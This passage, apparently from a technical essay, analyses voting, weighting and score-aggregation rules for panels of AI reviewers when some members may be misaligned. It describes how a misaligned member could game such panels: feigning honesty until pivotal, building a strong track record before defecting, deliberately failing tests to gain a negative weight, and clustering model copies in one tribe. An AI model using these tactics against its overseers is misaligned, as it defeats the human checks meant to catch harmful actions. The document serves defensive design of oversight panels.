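A lottery gives each member the equal share of influence that the theorem seems to rule out. The operator collects the votes, draws one member at random and adopts its vote. A member is pivotal only when the operator draws it, so its influence is exactly 1/n. This holds however the other members vote and whether or not their errors are correlated.

The lottery doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers fixed functions of the votes, and a lottery's result also depends on the draw. For any particular draw, the rule is a dictatorship. If the random bits that determine the draw count as inputs, they are the influential ones. Suppose three random bits choose one of eight members. Flipping one bit selects a different member, whose coin-flip vote differs from the first member's half the time, so each bit has an influence of 0.5. Whoever controls the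 random number generator therefore has far more power than any member. The draw also has to come after the votes, because otherwise a misaligned member could vote honestly until it knew that its vote would decide.

The theorem has a counterpart for rules that output a probability of yes. In November 2026, Blanc, Docter and colleagues published *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, which explains a proof that David Turturean found with an AI research system. If the probability of yes is a polynomial of degree d in the votes, some vote has influence at least a fixed power of the ratio of the variance to d. The lottery's probability of yes is the proportion of yes votes, which has degree 1. The lottery is compatible with this result because the proportion stays close to one half under coin-flip votes, so its variance is only 1/(4n).

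A lottery can be unsafe even though each member's average influence is low. If all eight honest reviewers reject a payment, a simple majority rule always stops it, but a lottery approves it one time in nine. A misaligned reviewer that can resubmit the payment will get it through after nine attempts on average. The lottery is also only as accurate as a typical single member.

A lottery needs a source of randomness that everyone trusts. If there is none, the members can try to make a random choice themselves, which computer scientists call collective coin flipping. In one solution, baton passing, one member starts with a baton, and each holder passes it to a randomly chosen member that has not yet held it. The last member to receive it becomes the leader and decides. A single misaligned member cannot improve its chances of being last. On a panel of nine with an honest starter, it becomes the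 leader with probability 1/8.

Several misaligned members can do better by always handing the baton to honest ones, which removes them as candidates for leader. With two misaligned members among the nine, one of them becomes leader 34% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone chose at random. With three, one of them becomes leader 65% of the time, compared with 37.5% under random choice.

On large panels, baton passing limits the influence of coalitions that are not too big. Ajtai and Linial (1993), in *The influence of large coalitions*, proved that a coalition of k of the n members has influence of order k/n, for k up to a threshold of order n/log n. Ben-Or and Linial had shown earlier that every game of this kind has coalitions with at least that much influence, so baton passing is the best possible up to a constant factor.

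More elaborate protocols withstand even larger coalitions. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2019), in *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions*, describe protocols by Alexander Russell and David Zuckerman and by Uriel Feige that resist a coalition of any fixed proportion below one half. If members can send long messages, these protocols take about log* n rounds. Log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reduce n to 1, and it is at most five for any panel that could exist. Extra rounds help because the coalition must commit itself in each round before seeing what honest members do in later ones. But these protocols produce only a fair coin toss or a leader. If the leader then decides alone, a misaligned leader can overrule everyone else, just as with a lottery.

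### One model in several seats

A coalition can have substantial influence even when each member has little. Suppose one misaligned model fills several of the nine seats and tries to get a yes, while the other members vote by coin toss. The table gives its chance of success if it holds the seats that help it most.

| Rule | No seats | 1 seat | 2 seats | 3 seats | 4 seats | 5 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
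| Simple majority | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Majority of majorities | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Tribes | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Under tribes, a model needs only three seats to force the outcome, because filling a whole tribe lets it make that tribe unanimous. It needs four seats under a majority of majorities, two in each of two groups, and five under simple majority. A majority of majorities is slightly safer than simple majority against a model with one, two or three seats, but a model with four well-placed seats controls the outcome completely.

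Three members can also force a no under the tribes rule if there is one in each tribe, since each can prevent its own tribe from being unanimous. Cherniavsky and Rudra call such members spies. This makes it hard to seat three copies of the same model safely. They can force a yes if they are all in one tribe and a no if there is one in each, so the operator has to put two in one tribe and one in another to prevent both. If the operator assigns seats at random, the copies can force a yes in 3 of the 84 possible arrangements and a no in 27.

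No balanced rule is better than simple majority at preventing a group from guaranteeing the outcome. Under any balanced rule for nine members, some group of five can guarantee a yes however the other four vote. This follows from the Sauer–Shelah theorem, a result about families of sets that Bourgain and colleagues apply to voting rules. A lottery avoids this limit only because its result depends on a random draw as well as the votes.

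The gap between the influence of one seat and that of several grows on larger panels. With 616 members in tribes of seven, each member has an influence of 0.008, yet seven seats in the same tribe guarantee a yes. Guaranteeing a no takes 88 seats, one in each tribe. Recursive majority is less fragile, but 64 well-placed seats out of 729 can still control it, whereas simple majority requires 365. An operator who cannot be sure that different seats run different models should therefore be wary of the tribes rule, even though each member has little influence.

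Przybyłowski points out that two members of the same tribe have more joint influence than a typical pair, so tribes is not the best rule for keeping every pair's influence low. His alternative, "hypertribes", uses larger tribes and lets members belong to several of them.

### Resisting large coalitions

A coalition may be content to get its way 98% of the time rather than always. In a simple majority vote among 10,001 members, 200 of them, or 2% of the panel, are enough for that if the rest vote by coin toss. The other members' votes nearly cancel out, typically leaving a margin of about 100, which a bloc of 200 can overcome. In general, swaying a simple majority takes a coalition of order √n members.

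Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem limits how much any other rule can improve on this. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, explains how to build a powerful coalition under any monotone rule by applying the theorem repeatedly. Each step picks the most influential remaining member and fixes its vote at yes. That member would have voted yes half the time anyway, so this raises the probability of a yes result by half its influence, an amount of order (log n)/n. After on the order of n/log n steps, the probability of yes is as close to 1 as desired. The same procedure works for no.

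Every balanced yes/no rule therefore has a coalition of order n/log n members that can control it, and that share of the panel shrinks toward zero as n grows. With a fixed proportion of the seats, say a tenth, a well-placed coalition fails with probability at most n^(−c) for some constant c. Benny Chor conjectured in 1989 that this probability would be exponentially small. Bourgain and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing balanced rules under which every coalition with slightly less than half the seats fails with probability at least n^(−C), for another constant C.

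In the other direction, Ajtai and Linial proved in 1993 that there are nearly balanced rules that only coalitions of order n/log² n or more can sway. Their proof used a random construction, so it established that such rules exist without specifying one. Later work provided explicit rules:

- Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman (2019), in *Explicit Two-Source Extractors and Resilient Functions*, constructed a monotone, almost balanced rule that resists coalitions of size n^(1−δ), for any δ > 0.
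- Meka, in *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial*, reached n/log² n with an explicit monotone rule.
- *Resilient functions* (2024) simplified the construction and brought the rule much closer to exact balance, with a deviation that shrinks as a power of n.

For any panel an operator is likely to run, these rules are only of theoretical interest. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, n/log² n overtakes the √n of simple majority only above 65,536 members.

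The results are different when members can send more than a yes or a no. Suppose nine reviewers each give a grade from 0 to 8, and the panel approves an action only if nobody gives it a 0. If the grades are random, the panel approves 35% of actions. One reviewer can guarantee rejection by giving a 0, but can raise the chance of approval only to 39%. Three reviewers working together can raise it only to 49%. On a large panel of this kind, with as many possible grades as members, no small coalition can force approval.

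In 1992 Jean Bourgain and four co-authors claimed that small coalitions could force either result under such rules too. Ehud Friedgut noticed that an example in their paper, equivalent to this grading rule, refuted the claim. He later conjectured that some small coalition can always force at least one of the two results. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) proved this in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, showing that a coalition of order n/√(log n) is enough for any number of grades.

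Their method is to keep giving members the lowest grade as long as this makes rejection noticeably more likely. If rejection becomes nearly certain, those members are the coalition. If further low grades stop helping before then, the remaining members have little total influence towards rejection, and a deep theorem of Hamed Hatami's shows that a small coalition can force approval. Friedgut asked ChatGPT-6 Astra to simplify the proof using a weaker theorem of his own. The new proof reduces the coalition's size to order n/(ε log n), where ε is the permitted chance of failure. For a fixed ε, this is the same order as for yes/no votes, so replacing votes with finer grades cannot protect a large panel against coalitions of this size.

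The best known yes/no rules withstand n/log² n misaligned members, and no balanced rule can withstand n/log n. Filmus and colleagues called closing this gap a longstanding open problem in 2019, and it was apparently still open in the autumn of 2026. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani's September paper gives the same two bounds, and Friedgut's improvement changes neither. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by early October, has no heading on the problem among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science.

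## What low influence costs in accuracy

Limiting each member's influence is only worthwhile if the panel still reaches the right answer. When members do little better than coin flips, the rules that keep influence low also make the most mistakes. This tradeoff is much weaker when members are right 70% of the time. Simple majority is then more accurate than a majority of majorities or tribes, and it also gives each member less influence.

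### Condorcet's jury theorem

If members err independently and each is right with the same probability, between 1/2 and 1, then by Condorcet's jury theorem, adding two members to an odd-sized panel always raises its accuracy, which approaches 1 as the panel grows. Mossel notes that the approach to 1 follows from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew in 1785, so Condorcet's contribution was to show that accuracy rises with each addition.

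Adding two members to the panel of nine changes the result only if the nine split five to four and both new members side with the four. At p = 0.7, the new members turn a wrong decision into a right one in 3.6% of cases and a right decision into a wrong one in 1.5%, so accuracy rises from 90.1% to 92.2%. The first change is more likely because it requires six right votes and five wrong ones, while the second requires five right and six wrong. If p is below 1/2, the second change is more likely and larger panels are less accurate.

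The theorem requires p to be above 1/2 on the question being decided, and a good average over many questions does not guarantee the accuracy that a constant p would give. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 14 advisers. If each adviser is right with probability 0.7 on every question, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. If the probability is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but the majority is right only 76.5% of the time.

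Simple majority is also the most accurate rule for such a panel. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting* and a short proof in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) both derive this from Bayes' rule. If yes and no are equally likely to be right before the vote, and k of the nine members vote yes, the odds that yes is right are (p/q)^(2k−9) to 1, where q = 1 − p. These odds favour whichever side has more votes, so whenever another rule sides with the minority, it picks the answer that is less likely to be right.

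A majority of majorities can give the wrong answer even when five of the nine members are right. If the four wrong votes fall two each in two of the groups, those groups outvote the third. This happens in 27 of the 126 ways that four members can be wrong. In 27 mirror-image cases only four members are right and still win, but these are less likely, and when each member is right with probability p = 0.7, the net loss is 2.1 percentage points. Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, prove that grouping lowers accuracy for every p between 1/2 and 1. On large panels the loss is greatest when the number of groups equals the number of members in each group, as in the panel of nine. They also found that grouping can help when groups differ in both abstention rate and competence, because each group keeps its full vote however many of its members abstain.

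### The Margulis–Russo formula

Accuracy and influence are linked by a formula that follows from the one for the cost of a wrong vote. A panel's accuracy is b + pI, where p is member i's competence and neither b nor the member's influence I depends on it. A small improvement in that member alone therefore raises the panel's accuracy by I times as much. If all members improve together, the gains add up:

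dA/dp = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ

Here A is the panel's accuracy and every influence is measured at the current p. The equation is the Margulis–Russo formula, which holds for every monotone rule. For a rule such as tribes, which treats yes and no differently, A and the influences are averages over the two possible right answers. Cerf (2024) gives an elementary proof in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* and points out that the sum on the right equals the expected number of pivotal members.

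On the panel of nine at p = 0.7, the influences add up to about 1.2, so raising each member's competence by one percentage point raises the panel's accuracy by about 1.2 points. The same improvement adds about 2.5 points at p = 0.5 and only 0.04 at p = 0.9, where the panel is almost always right already.

The formula explains why simple majority has the largest total influence under coin-flip votes. This influence equals the rate at which a rule's accuracy rises as p starts to increase from 1/2. Every rule is right half the time when p is 1/2, and simple majority is the most accurate rule at every p above 1/2, so its accuracy must start rising at least as fast as any other rule's.

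Counting votes gives the same answer. Under a monotone rule, a member's vote always matches the result when the member is pivotal, and matches it half the time otherwise. A member's influence is therefore the probability that it agrees with the result minus the probability that it disagrees. Total influence is the average number of members who agree with the result minus the average number who disagree, so it is largest when the bigger side always wins. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020) mentions that Rousseau apparently recommended majority voting for this reason in 1762.

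Near p = 1/2, then, an operator can't lower everyone's influence without losing accuracy. With nine members, the total influence under coin-flip votes is 2.46 for simple majority, 2.25 for a majority of majorities, 1.72 for tribes and 1 for a lottery. At p = 0.51, their accuracies, in the same order, are 52.5%, 52.2%, 51.7% and 51.0%. Mossel proves that when p is between 1/2 and 1, the dictator rule, whose accuracy is p, is the least accurate of all balanced monotone rules. A lottery among equally competent members also has accuracy p, so it does no better than a dictator.

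### Four rules at p = 0.7

The order changes when the members are competent.

| Rule, nine members, p = 0.7 | Accuracy, all honest | Influence of each member | Accuracy, one always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.901 | 0.136 | 0.806 |
| Majority of majorities | 0.880 | 0.142 | 0.781 |
| Tribes (average over both right answers) | 0.819 | 0.148 | 0.715 |
| Lottery | 0.700 | 0.111 | 0.622 |

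Under coin-flip votes, simple majority gave each member twice as much influence as it does here, and more than any of the other three rules did. Under each of these rules, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1 as p goes from 1/2 to 1, so by the Margulis–Russo formula the total influence must average exactly 1 over that range. A rule with high influence near 1/2 must therefore have low influence at higher values of p. Above a p of about 0.72, simple majority gives each member less influence than the lottery does.

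An operator who chose the rule with the lowest influence would pick the lottery, which does worst in the last column. An always-wrong member lowers accuracy by 7.8 points under the lottery and 9.5 under simple majority, but the lottery starts 20 points lower and ends up less accurate than a single honest reviewer. The operator should therefore choose the rule that is most accurate with the bad member present. Influence determines how much accuracy that member takes away, but the rule's starting accuracy usually matters more.

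Simple majority is in fact the best monotone rule by this standard, and not only the best of these four. Suppose one of the nine members always votes wrongly and the operator doesn't know which. When k members are on the larger side, the odds that this side is right are

((9 − k)/k) · (p/q)^(2k−9) to 1.

At p = 0.7 this gives odds of 1.9 to 1 in favour of the larger side for a five–four split and 47 to 1 for an eight–one split. The odds favour the larger side for every split from five–four to eight–one as long as p is above about 0.574. A unanimous vote, however, must be wrong if one member always is. A rule that reversed unanimous votes would not be monotone, and it would improve accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point at p = 0.7. Simple majority is equally accurate whichever seat the bad member holds, so any other monotone rule does no better than simple majority for at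 least one placement of that member.

If p is below about 0.55, the other three rules all do slightly better than simple majority against an always-wrong member. But all four rules are right less than half the time in that range, so choosing at random would be more accurate. If a misaligned member behaves well until a case worth attacking comes up, the operator should judge the panel by the honest members' competence on cases of that kind, which may be much lower than their average.

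Heilman considers a stronger attacker, who sees all the votes and then changes a fixed number of them. Among balanced rules, simple majority leaves the fewest combinations of votes in which this attacker can change the result. With nine members and one changed vote, the attacker succeeds in 49% of combinations under simple majority and 70% under a majority of majorities. Each member has less influence under a majority of majorities when votes are coin flips, but more combinations contain at least one member whose vote decides the result. This helps an attacker who can see the votes before choosing which one to change.

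The case for simple majority is weaker if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. With one always-wrong member, the tribes rule approves 13.8% of bad actions, compared with 19.4% for simple majority, but it rejects 43% of good actions, compared with 19%. An operator who mainly wants to avoid approving bad actions can do better by raising the quota to six votes, which approves 5.8% of bad actions and rejects 45% of good ones.

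### How quickly majority's influence falls

On a panel of n = 2m + 1 members, one member is pivotal under simple majority when the other 2m split evenly. Its influence is

I = C(2m, m) · (pq)^m ≈ (4pq)^m / √(πm),

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m members out of 2m, which is about 4^m/√(πm). If p is 1/2, then 4pq is 1 and only the slow square-root decline remains. For any higher p, 4pq is less than 1, so the influence falls exponentially. At p = 0.7 it is 0.84, and every two extra members reduce each member's influence by at least 16%. The probability of a wrong majority falls at the same exponential rate. Sasahara and colleagues use the bound (4pq)^(n/2).

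| Members | Influence, coin-flip votes | Influence, p = 0.7 | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.273 | 0.136 | 0.901 | 0.806 |
| 15 | 0.209 | 0.062 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| 21 | 0.176 | 0.031 | 0.974 | 0.952 |
| 29 | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.988 | 0.979 |

If one of the nine reviewers is always wrong, adding six honest reviewers restores the original accuracy, giving a panel of 15 that is right 90.7% of the time. Adding four is not enough. The number needed depends on the honest reviewers' competence, and is ten at p = 0.6 and four at p = 0.8. Panel size matters much less. On a large panel, one always-wrong member multiplies the probability of a wrong result by about 1/(2q), or 1.67 at p = 0.7, and each extra pair of honest members multiplies it by about 0.84. Three pairs are therefore enough to offset the bad member. For example, a panel of 25 with one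 bad member is slightly more accurate than a panel of 19 with none.

The advantage of tribes on large panels also disappears. On the panel of 616 members in tribes of seven, at p = 0.7, each member's influence on actions that deserve rejection is about 0.0007, compared with a value of order 10⁻²⁵ under simple majority. Influence is this small only if the members' errors are independent.

Gil Kalai's theorem about the Shapley–Shubik index has a counterpart for influence at a single value of p above 1/2. Häggström and colleagues state that a monotone rule that treats yes and no alike reaches any target accuracy below 1 if every member's influence at p is low enough. The theorem does not cover lotteries.

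On large panels, low-influence rules still require members to be individually more accurate. Mossel shows that a monotone rule that treats yes and no alike and gives all seats equivalent roles reaches any fixed accuracy once p exceeds 1/2 by order 1/log n. For simple majority, an excess of order 1/√n is enough. With 616 members, tribes of seven need a p of about 0.60 to be right 90% of the time, whereas simple majority needs about 0.53.

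### Why an accurate panel often looks divided

An operator who sees the individual votes might take disagreement as a sign that something is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often to expect it from honest, independent advisers. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side, because one adviser's error is enough to explain a lone dissent. With K advisers, the probability of a visible split is

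1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p).

The nine reviewers at p = 0.7 are visibly split, with at least two on each side, about 80% of the time, although the majority is right 90% of the time. Better advisers disagree less often, but they still disagree on a large enough panel. With 20 advisers at p = 0.9, the panel is visibly split 61% of the time, although the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

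As the panel grows, the probabilities of a correct majority and of a visible split both approach 1. If each of K advisers is right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4pq)^(K/2), and the probability of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like p^K. These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, which gives p = 0.8. At or above that value, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below it, splits eventually become more likely, starting with 6 advisers at p = 0.6, 14 at p = 0.7 and 32 at p = 0.75.

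These results come from the binomial model and simulations. Sasahara and colleagues did not test real panels or establish how users respond to seeing a split. They do show that a narrower majority is less likely to be right. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. On the panel of nine, a five to four majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

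A split is weak evidence of a misaligned member. If one of the nine reviewers always votes wrongly, the panel splits in 94% of cases instead of 80%. An operator could detect that difference in a log of a few hundred votes, but not from a single decision.

### Majority panels of model judges

The nine-judge panel that Kohli tested barely beat its best member on the first set of sentence pairs. It did worse than its best member on three other tasks of 1,000 items each: a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a choice between two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) and a choice between two chatbot answers (RewardBench).

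| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, removing just one judge made the panel more accurate for six of the nine judges. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

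An operator who cared only about accuracy and knew which judge was best could use that judge alone on three of the four tasks. But that judge would then have an influence of 1 and could decide every case if it were misaligned. Using the panel instead avoids depending on one model, but lowers accuracy by 6.5 points on the SNLI task. The operator also needs correctly labelled items to find out which judge is best.

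Choosing the members more carefully recovers some of the lost accuracy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports the accuracy, on four datasets, of every possible panel of five (201,376 panels) and of seven (about 3.4 million) drawn from 32 judges. In each of the eight combinations of dataset and panel size, between 109 and 577,093 panels were more accurate than the one made up of the judges with the highest individual accuracy. One selection method that replaced at most two members of that panel improved its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. It found the most accurate panel in four of the eight cases and came within half a point of it in the others.

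Adding copies of one model to a jury does little to improve its accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports results for juries of copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on LLMBar, a test of judging. One copy was right 46.3% of the time, three copies 47.5% and five copies 48.2%. Because a single copy was right less than half the time, the jury theorem predicts that five independent voters of the same quality would do worse, at about 43%. The copies' votes were not independent, so accuracy hardly changed.

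Panels of different models have done better against deliberate manipulation. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable single judge and 19.3% of the time against a majority vote of seven judges.

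## Weighted votes and combined scores

The comparisons so far assumed that all honest members are equally competent. Suppose instead that one of five reviewers is right 90% of the time, two are right 70% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 84.4% of the time, so an operator would do better to follow the best reviewer alone. Weighted votes can be more accurate than either, but they give the most influence to the member with the best record, and a misaligned member can build a good record on purpose.

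### The most accurate weights

Suppose that the members err independently, and that yes and no are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. A vote from a member with competence p then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p). This is 9 for the best reviewer, about 2.3 for a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule gives each member the weight

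w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the side with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the same theorem and also credit a 1979 proof by Shapley. If one answer is likelier than the other beforehand, they keep these weights and require a larger majority for the less likely answer.

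Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof that log-odds weights are the most accurate among rules that treat yes and no alike. They pair each pattern of right and wrong votes with its opposite, in which every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote becomes right. Any such rule reaches the correct decision for only one of the two patterns, and with log-odds weights it is always the more likely one.

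A member's weight depends only on its own competence, but its power also depends on the other members. In Shapley and Grofman's example of three voters with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule always follows the third voter. If the first voter improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes simple majority. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that with two members, the best rule follows the more competent one.

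On the panel of five, the weights are 2.20, 0.85, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.41. The four lighter weights add up to 2.51, so the best member decides the outcome unless all the others oppose it. The panel is right 90.5% of the time, barely more often than its best member. Under coin-flip votes, the best member has an influence of 0.875 with 47% of the weight, so its influence exceeds its share of the weight, as on the earlier panel with a quota of four. If its competence were above about 0.925, it would outweigh all the others together. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the general condition for this and shows that with K possible answers the weight becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)).

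### When the best member is the misaligned one

The table compares the log-odds weights with equal weights and with a compromise that caps the best member's weight.

| Weights | All honest | Best member always wrong | One 0.7 member always wrong | One 0.6 member always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.905 | 0.176 | 0.857 | 0.868 |
| Capped | 0.889 | 0.412 | 0.727 | 0.848 |
| Equal | 0.844 | 0.563 | 0.652 | 0.697 |

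With log-odds weights, the best member's vote decides 81% of cases, so making that member always wrong lowers the group's accuracy by 0.9 × 0.81, or 73 percentage points. With equal weights, its vote decides 31% of cases, and accuracy falls by 28 points. Equal weights are more accurate on average if the chance that the best member is always wrong exceeds about 14%.

This calculation assumes that only the best member might be misaligned. If exactly one member is always wrong and it is equally likely to be any of the five, log-odds weights give an average accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 65.2% for equal weights. Log-odds weights do better because they give little influence to a misaligned member that is any of the other four. Equal weights therefore make the most sense when the operator fears that a capable model is hiding its aims, since such a model would probably have the best record.

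The operator caps the weights by treating every member as at most 80% competent, which cuts the best member's weight from 2.20 to 1.39. The best member then needs support from a 0.7 member or both 0.6 members to win the vote. This rule beats both alternatives when the chance that the best member is always wrong is between about 6% and 23%. The log-odds formula gives the same rule if the operator includes that chance in the estimate of competence. For example, a member with a 10% chance of being always wrong, and a competence of 0.9 otherwise, is right 81% of the time.

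The log-odds weights may not be best when voters' errors are correlated. Shapley and Grofman describe nine voters in three groups of three. In each group one voter, whom nobody can identify, is always wrong, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time, but taking the majority within each group and then the majority of the three results is right 90.5% of the time, because each group contains one bad voter. An operator who knew that three copies of a misaligned model were on the panel could use this method by putting one copy in each group.

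Weighted majorities have one guarantee that holds even when members' errors are correlated. Suppose every member is right with probability p above 1/2, and no member's effect, calculated from whether votes are right or wrong instead of yes or no, is more than δ. Häggström and colleagues prove that the panel's accuracy is then at least 1 − δp(1 − p)/(p − ½). For the nine independent reviewers, this bound is 85.7%, and the actual accuracy is 90.1%. Häggström and colleagues also prove that no other monotone rule that treats yes and no alike has such a guarantee.

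### Learning weights from a track record

Operators have to estimate competence, usually from cases with known answers. A reviewer that has been right five times out of five has an estimated competence of 1, which gives it an infinite weight. When data are scarce, Berend and Kontorovich weight each reviewer by its estimated competence minus ½, so no weight can exceed ½. With accurate estimates, this method would weight the panel of five in the ratio 4:2:2:1:1, which is the same as the capped rule if ties go against the best member.

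They also calculate how much data is enough to estimate log-odds weights. By their formula, there is 95% confidence that all five estimated weights are within 0.5 of the true ones when each member has about 5,400 labelled cases. The formula is conservative, since the standard error of the best member's weight is only about 0.33 with 100 cases. Ai and colleagues avoid labelled cases by estimating competence from the correlations between the models' answers, and their methods outperformed majority voting.

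*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) prevents infinite weights by adding one to each member's counts of right and wrong answers. A member with five right answers out of five then gets a weight of ln 6, or 1.8. But the weight keeps growing as a member gets more answers right. A misaligned member that answers 1,000 out of 1,000 test cases correctly gets a weight of 6.9. Overruling it would take nine honest members with a competence of 0.7, all voting against it.

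The log-odds formula gives a negative weight to a member that is usually wrong. As Li points out, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the panel can reverse its vote. A member that always errs is therefore harmless once the operator has noticed. But negative weights make the rule non-monotone, meaning that a no vote can make approval more likely. A misaligned member could deliberately fail its tests to get a negative weight, then vote no on a bad action to help it pass. Ai and colleagues instead exclude models that do worse than chance, which prevents this.

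Li also compared full panels with panels of only the most accurate judges, on four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges each. Dropping weak judges could improve raw accuracy. But after Li adjusted the panels' stated probabilities to match how often they were right, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top five judges on all four.

An operator can also update the weights after every decision. In the multiplicative weights method, which dates to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's work in the late 1980s, all members start with equal weight and lose a fixed fraction of their current weight each time they are wrong. For each case, the operator draws a member with probability proportional to its weight and follows its vote. The method's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single member. With a suitable fraction, the expected regret over T cases is at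 most √(T ln n / 2) for n members, however they vote. For nine members and 10,000 cases, this bound is about 105 mistakes, or about one per hundred cases.

The guarantee doesn't require members to be independent or honest, but it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one of the nine members is misaligned and votes correctly on the first 1,000 cases, while each honest member makes about 300 mistakes. The misaligned member then has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the operator follows it almost every time. Each wrong vote reduces its weight by only 4%. From then on, it could make about 250 more mistakes than a typical honest member before the other eight together outweighed it. If it votes wrongly on only ten large payments, it still has the best record on the panel, and the regret guarantee still holds.

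Keeping a separate record of each member's performance on high-stakes cases would help if the operator had enough of those cases. But a misaligned member that can tell tests from real decisions can pass every test, and then only a limit on its weight restricts its influence.

### Averages, medians and extremes

Suppose five reviewers score how dangerous an action is, from 0 to 1, and the panel blocks the action if the combined score is 0.7 or higher. Four honest reviewers give scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The fifth is misaligned and gives a 0 to help the action pass.

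| Rule | Result if the fifth score is 0 | Result if the fifth score is 1 | Does a score of 0 get the action through? | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.84 | Yes | 1/5 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest) | 0.77 | 0.83 | No | 2/5 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.80 | No | 3/5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.70 | Yes | 1/5 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 1 | No | 1/5 |

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of scores that could move the result arbitrarily far if they could take any value. A single huge score can do this to the mean, but bad scores can't do it to the median as long as they are a minority. The trimmed mean is in between, and the operator has to decide in advance how many scores to drop.

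A bounded scale makes the mean safer than its breakdown point suggests. With scores from 0 to 1, one member of n can move the mean by at most 1/n, which is 0.2 on this panel and 0.02 on a panel of 50. The median can move by more than 1/n. If the honest scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the fifth reviewer can set it anywhere from 0 to 1.

Comparing the median with a threshold is the same as taking a majority vote on whether each score reaches the threshold. The misaligned reviewer decides the result only when exactly two of the four honest scores are 0.7 or higher. With the mean, it decides the result whenever the honest scores average between 0.625 and 0.875. Competent reviewers will often give a dangerous action scores that average in that range, even when they all agree that the panel should block it.

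*Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* (Kurz, 2018) extends the Banzhaf index to numerical scores by measuring how far one member can move the result once the others have given their scores. If the other four scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, one member can move the result by exactly 0.2 on average under all five rules in the table. The median's advantage therefore depends on honest members giving similar scores, so that the two middle scores are close together.

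With five jurors, taking the median guarantees that two bad scores cannot push the result outside the range of the other three, but they can still move it within that range. Some operators overestimate this protection. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses five models to score harm in medical answers, asserts that if two jurors are adversarial, the median still equals the median of the three reliable ones. But if the reliable scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and the adversarial jurors both give 0, the panel's median is 0.6 instead of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the answer would pass, although the reliable jurors alone would have blocked it.

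The median also wastes information when no model is misaligned. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of a large panel is about 64% as efficient as the mean, so the median of 100 scores is about as precise as the mean of 64. On a panel of five, the median is about 70% as efficient as the mean, and the trimmed mean is about 88% as efficient. Operators can also take the median of the probabilities that models assign to each possible output, but they then need to rescale the medians to add up to one.

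A weighted median lets the operator trust some members more than others. The operator sorts the scores and adds up the members' weights, starting from the lowest score. The score at which the sum passes half the total weight is the weighted median. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1, Kurz finds that the first three members have equal influence and the fourth has none. Under the log-odds weights from the panel of five, the weighted median is the best member's score if that score is within the range of the other four, and otherwise the nearest of their scores. If the best member gives the 0 in the example above, the result is 0.7 and the panel still blocks the action.

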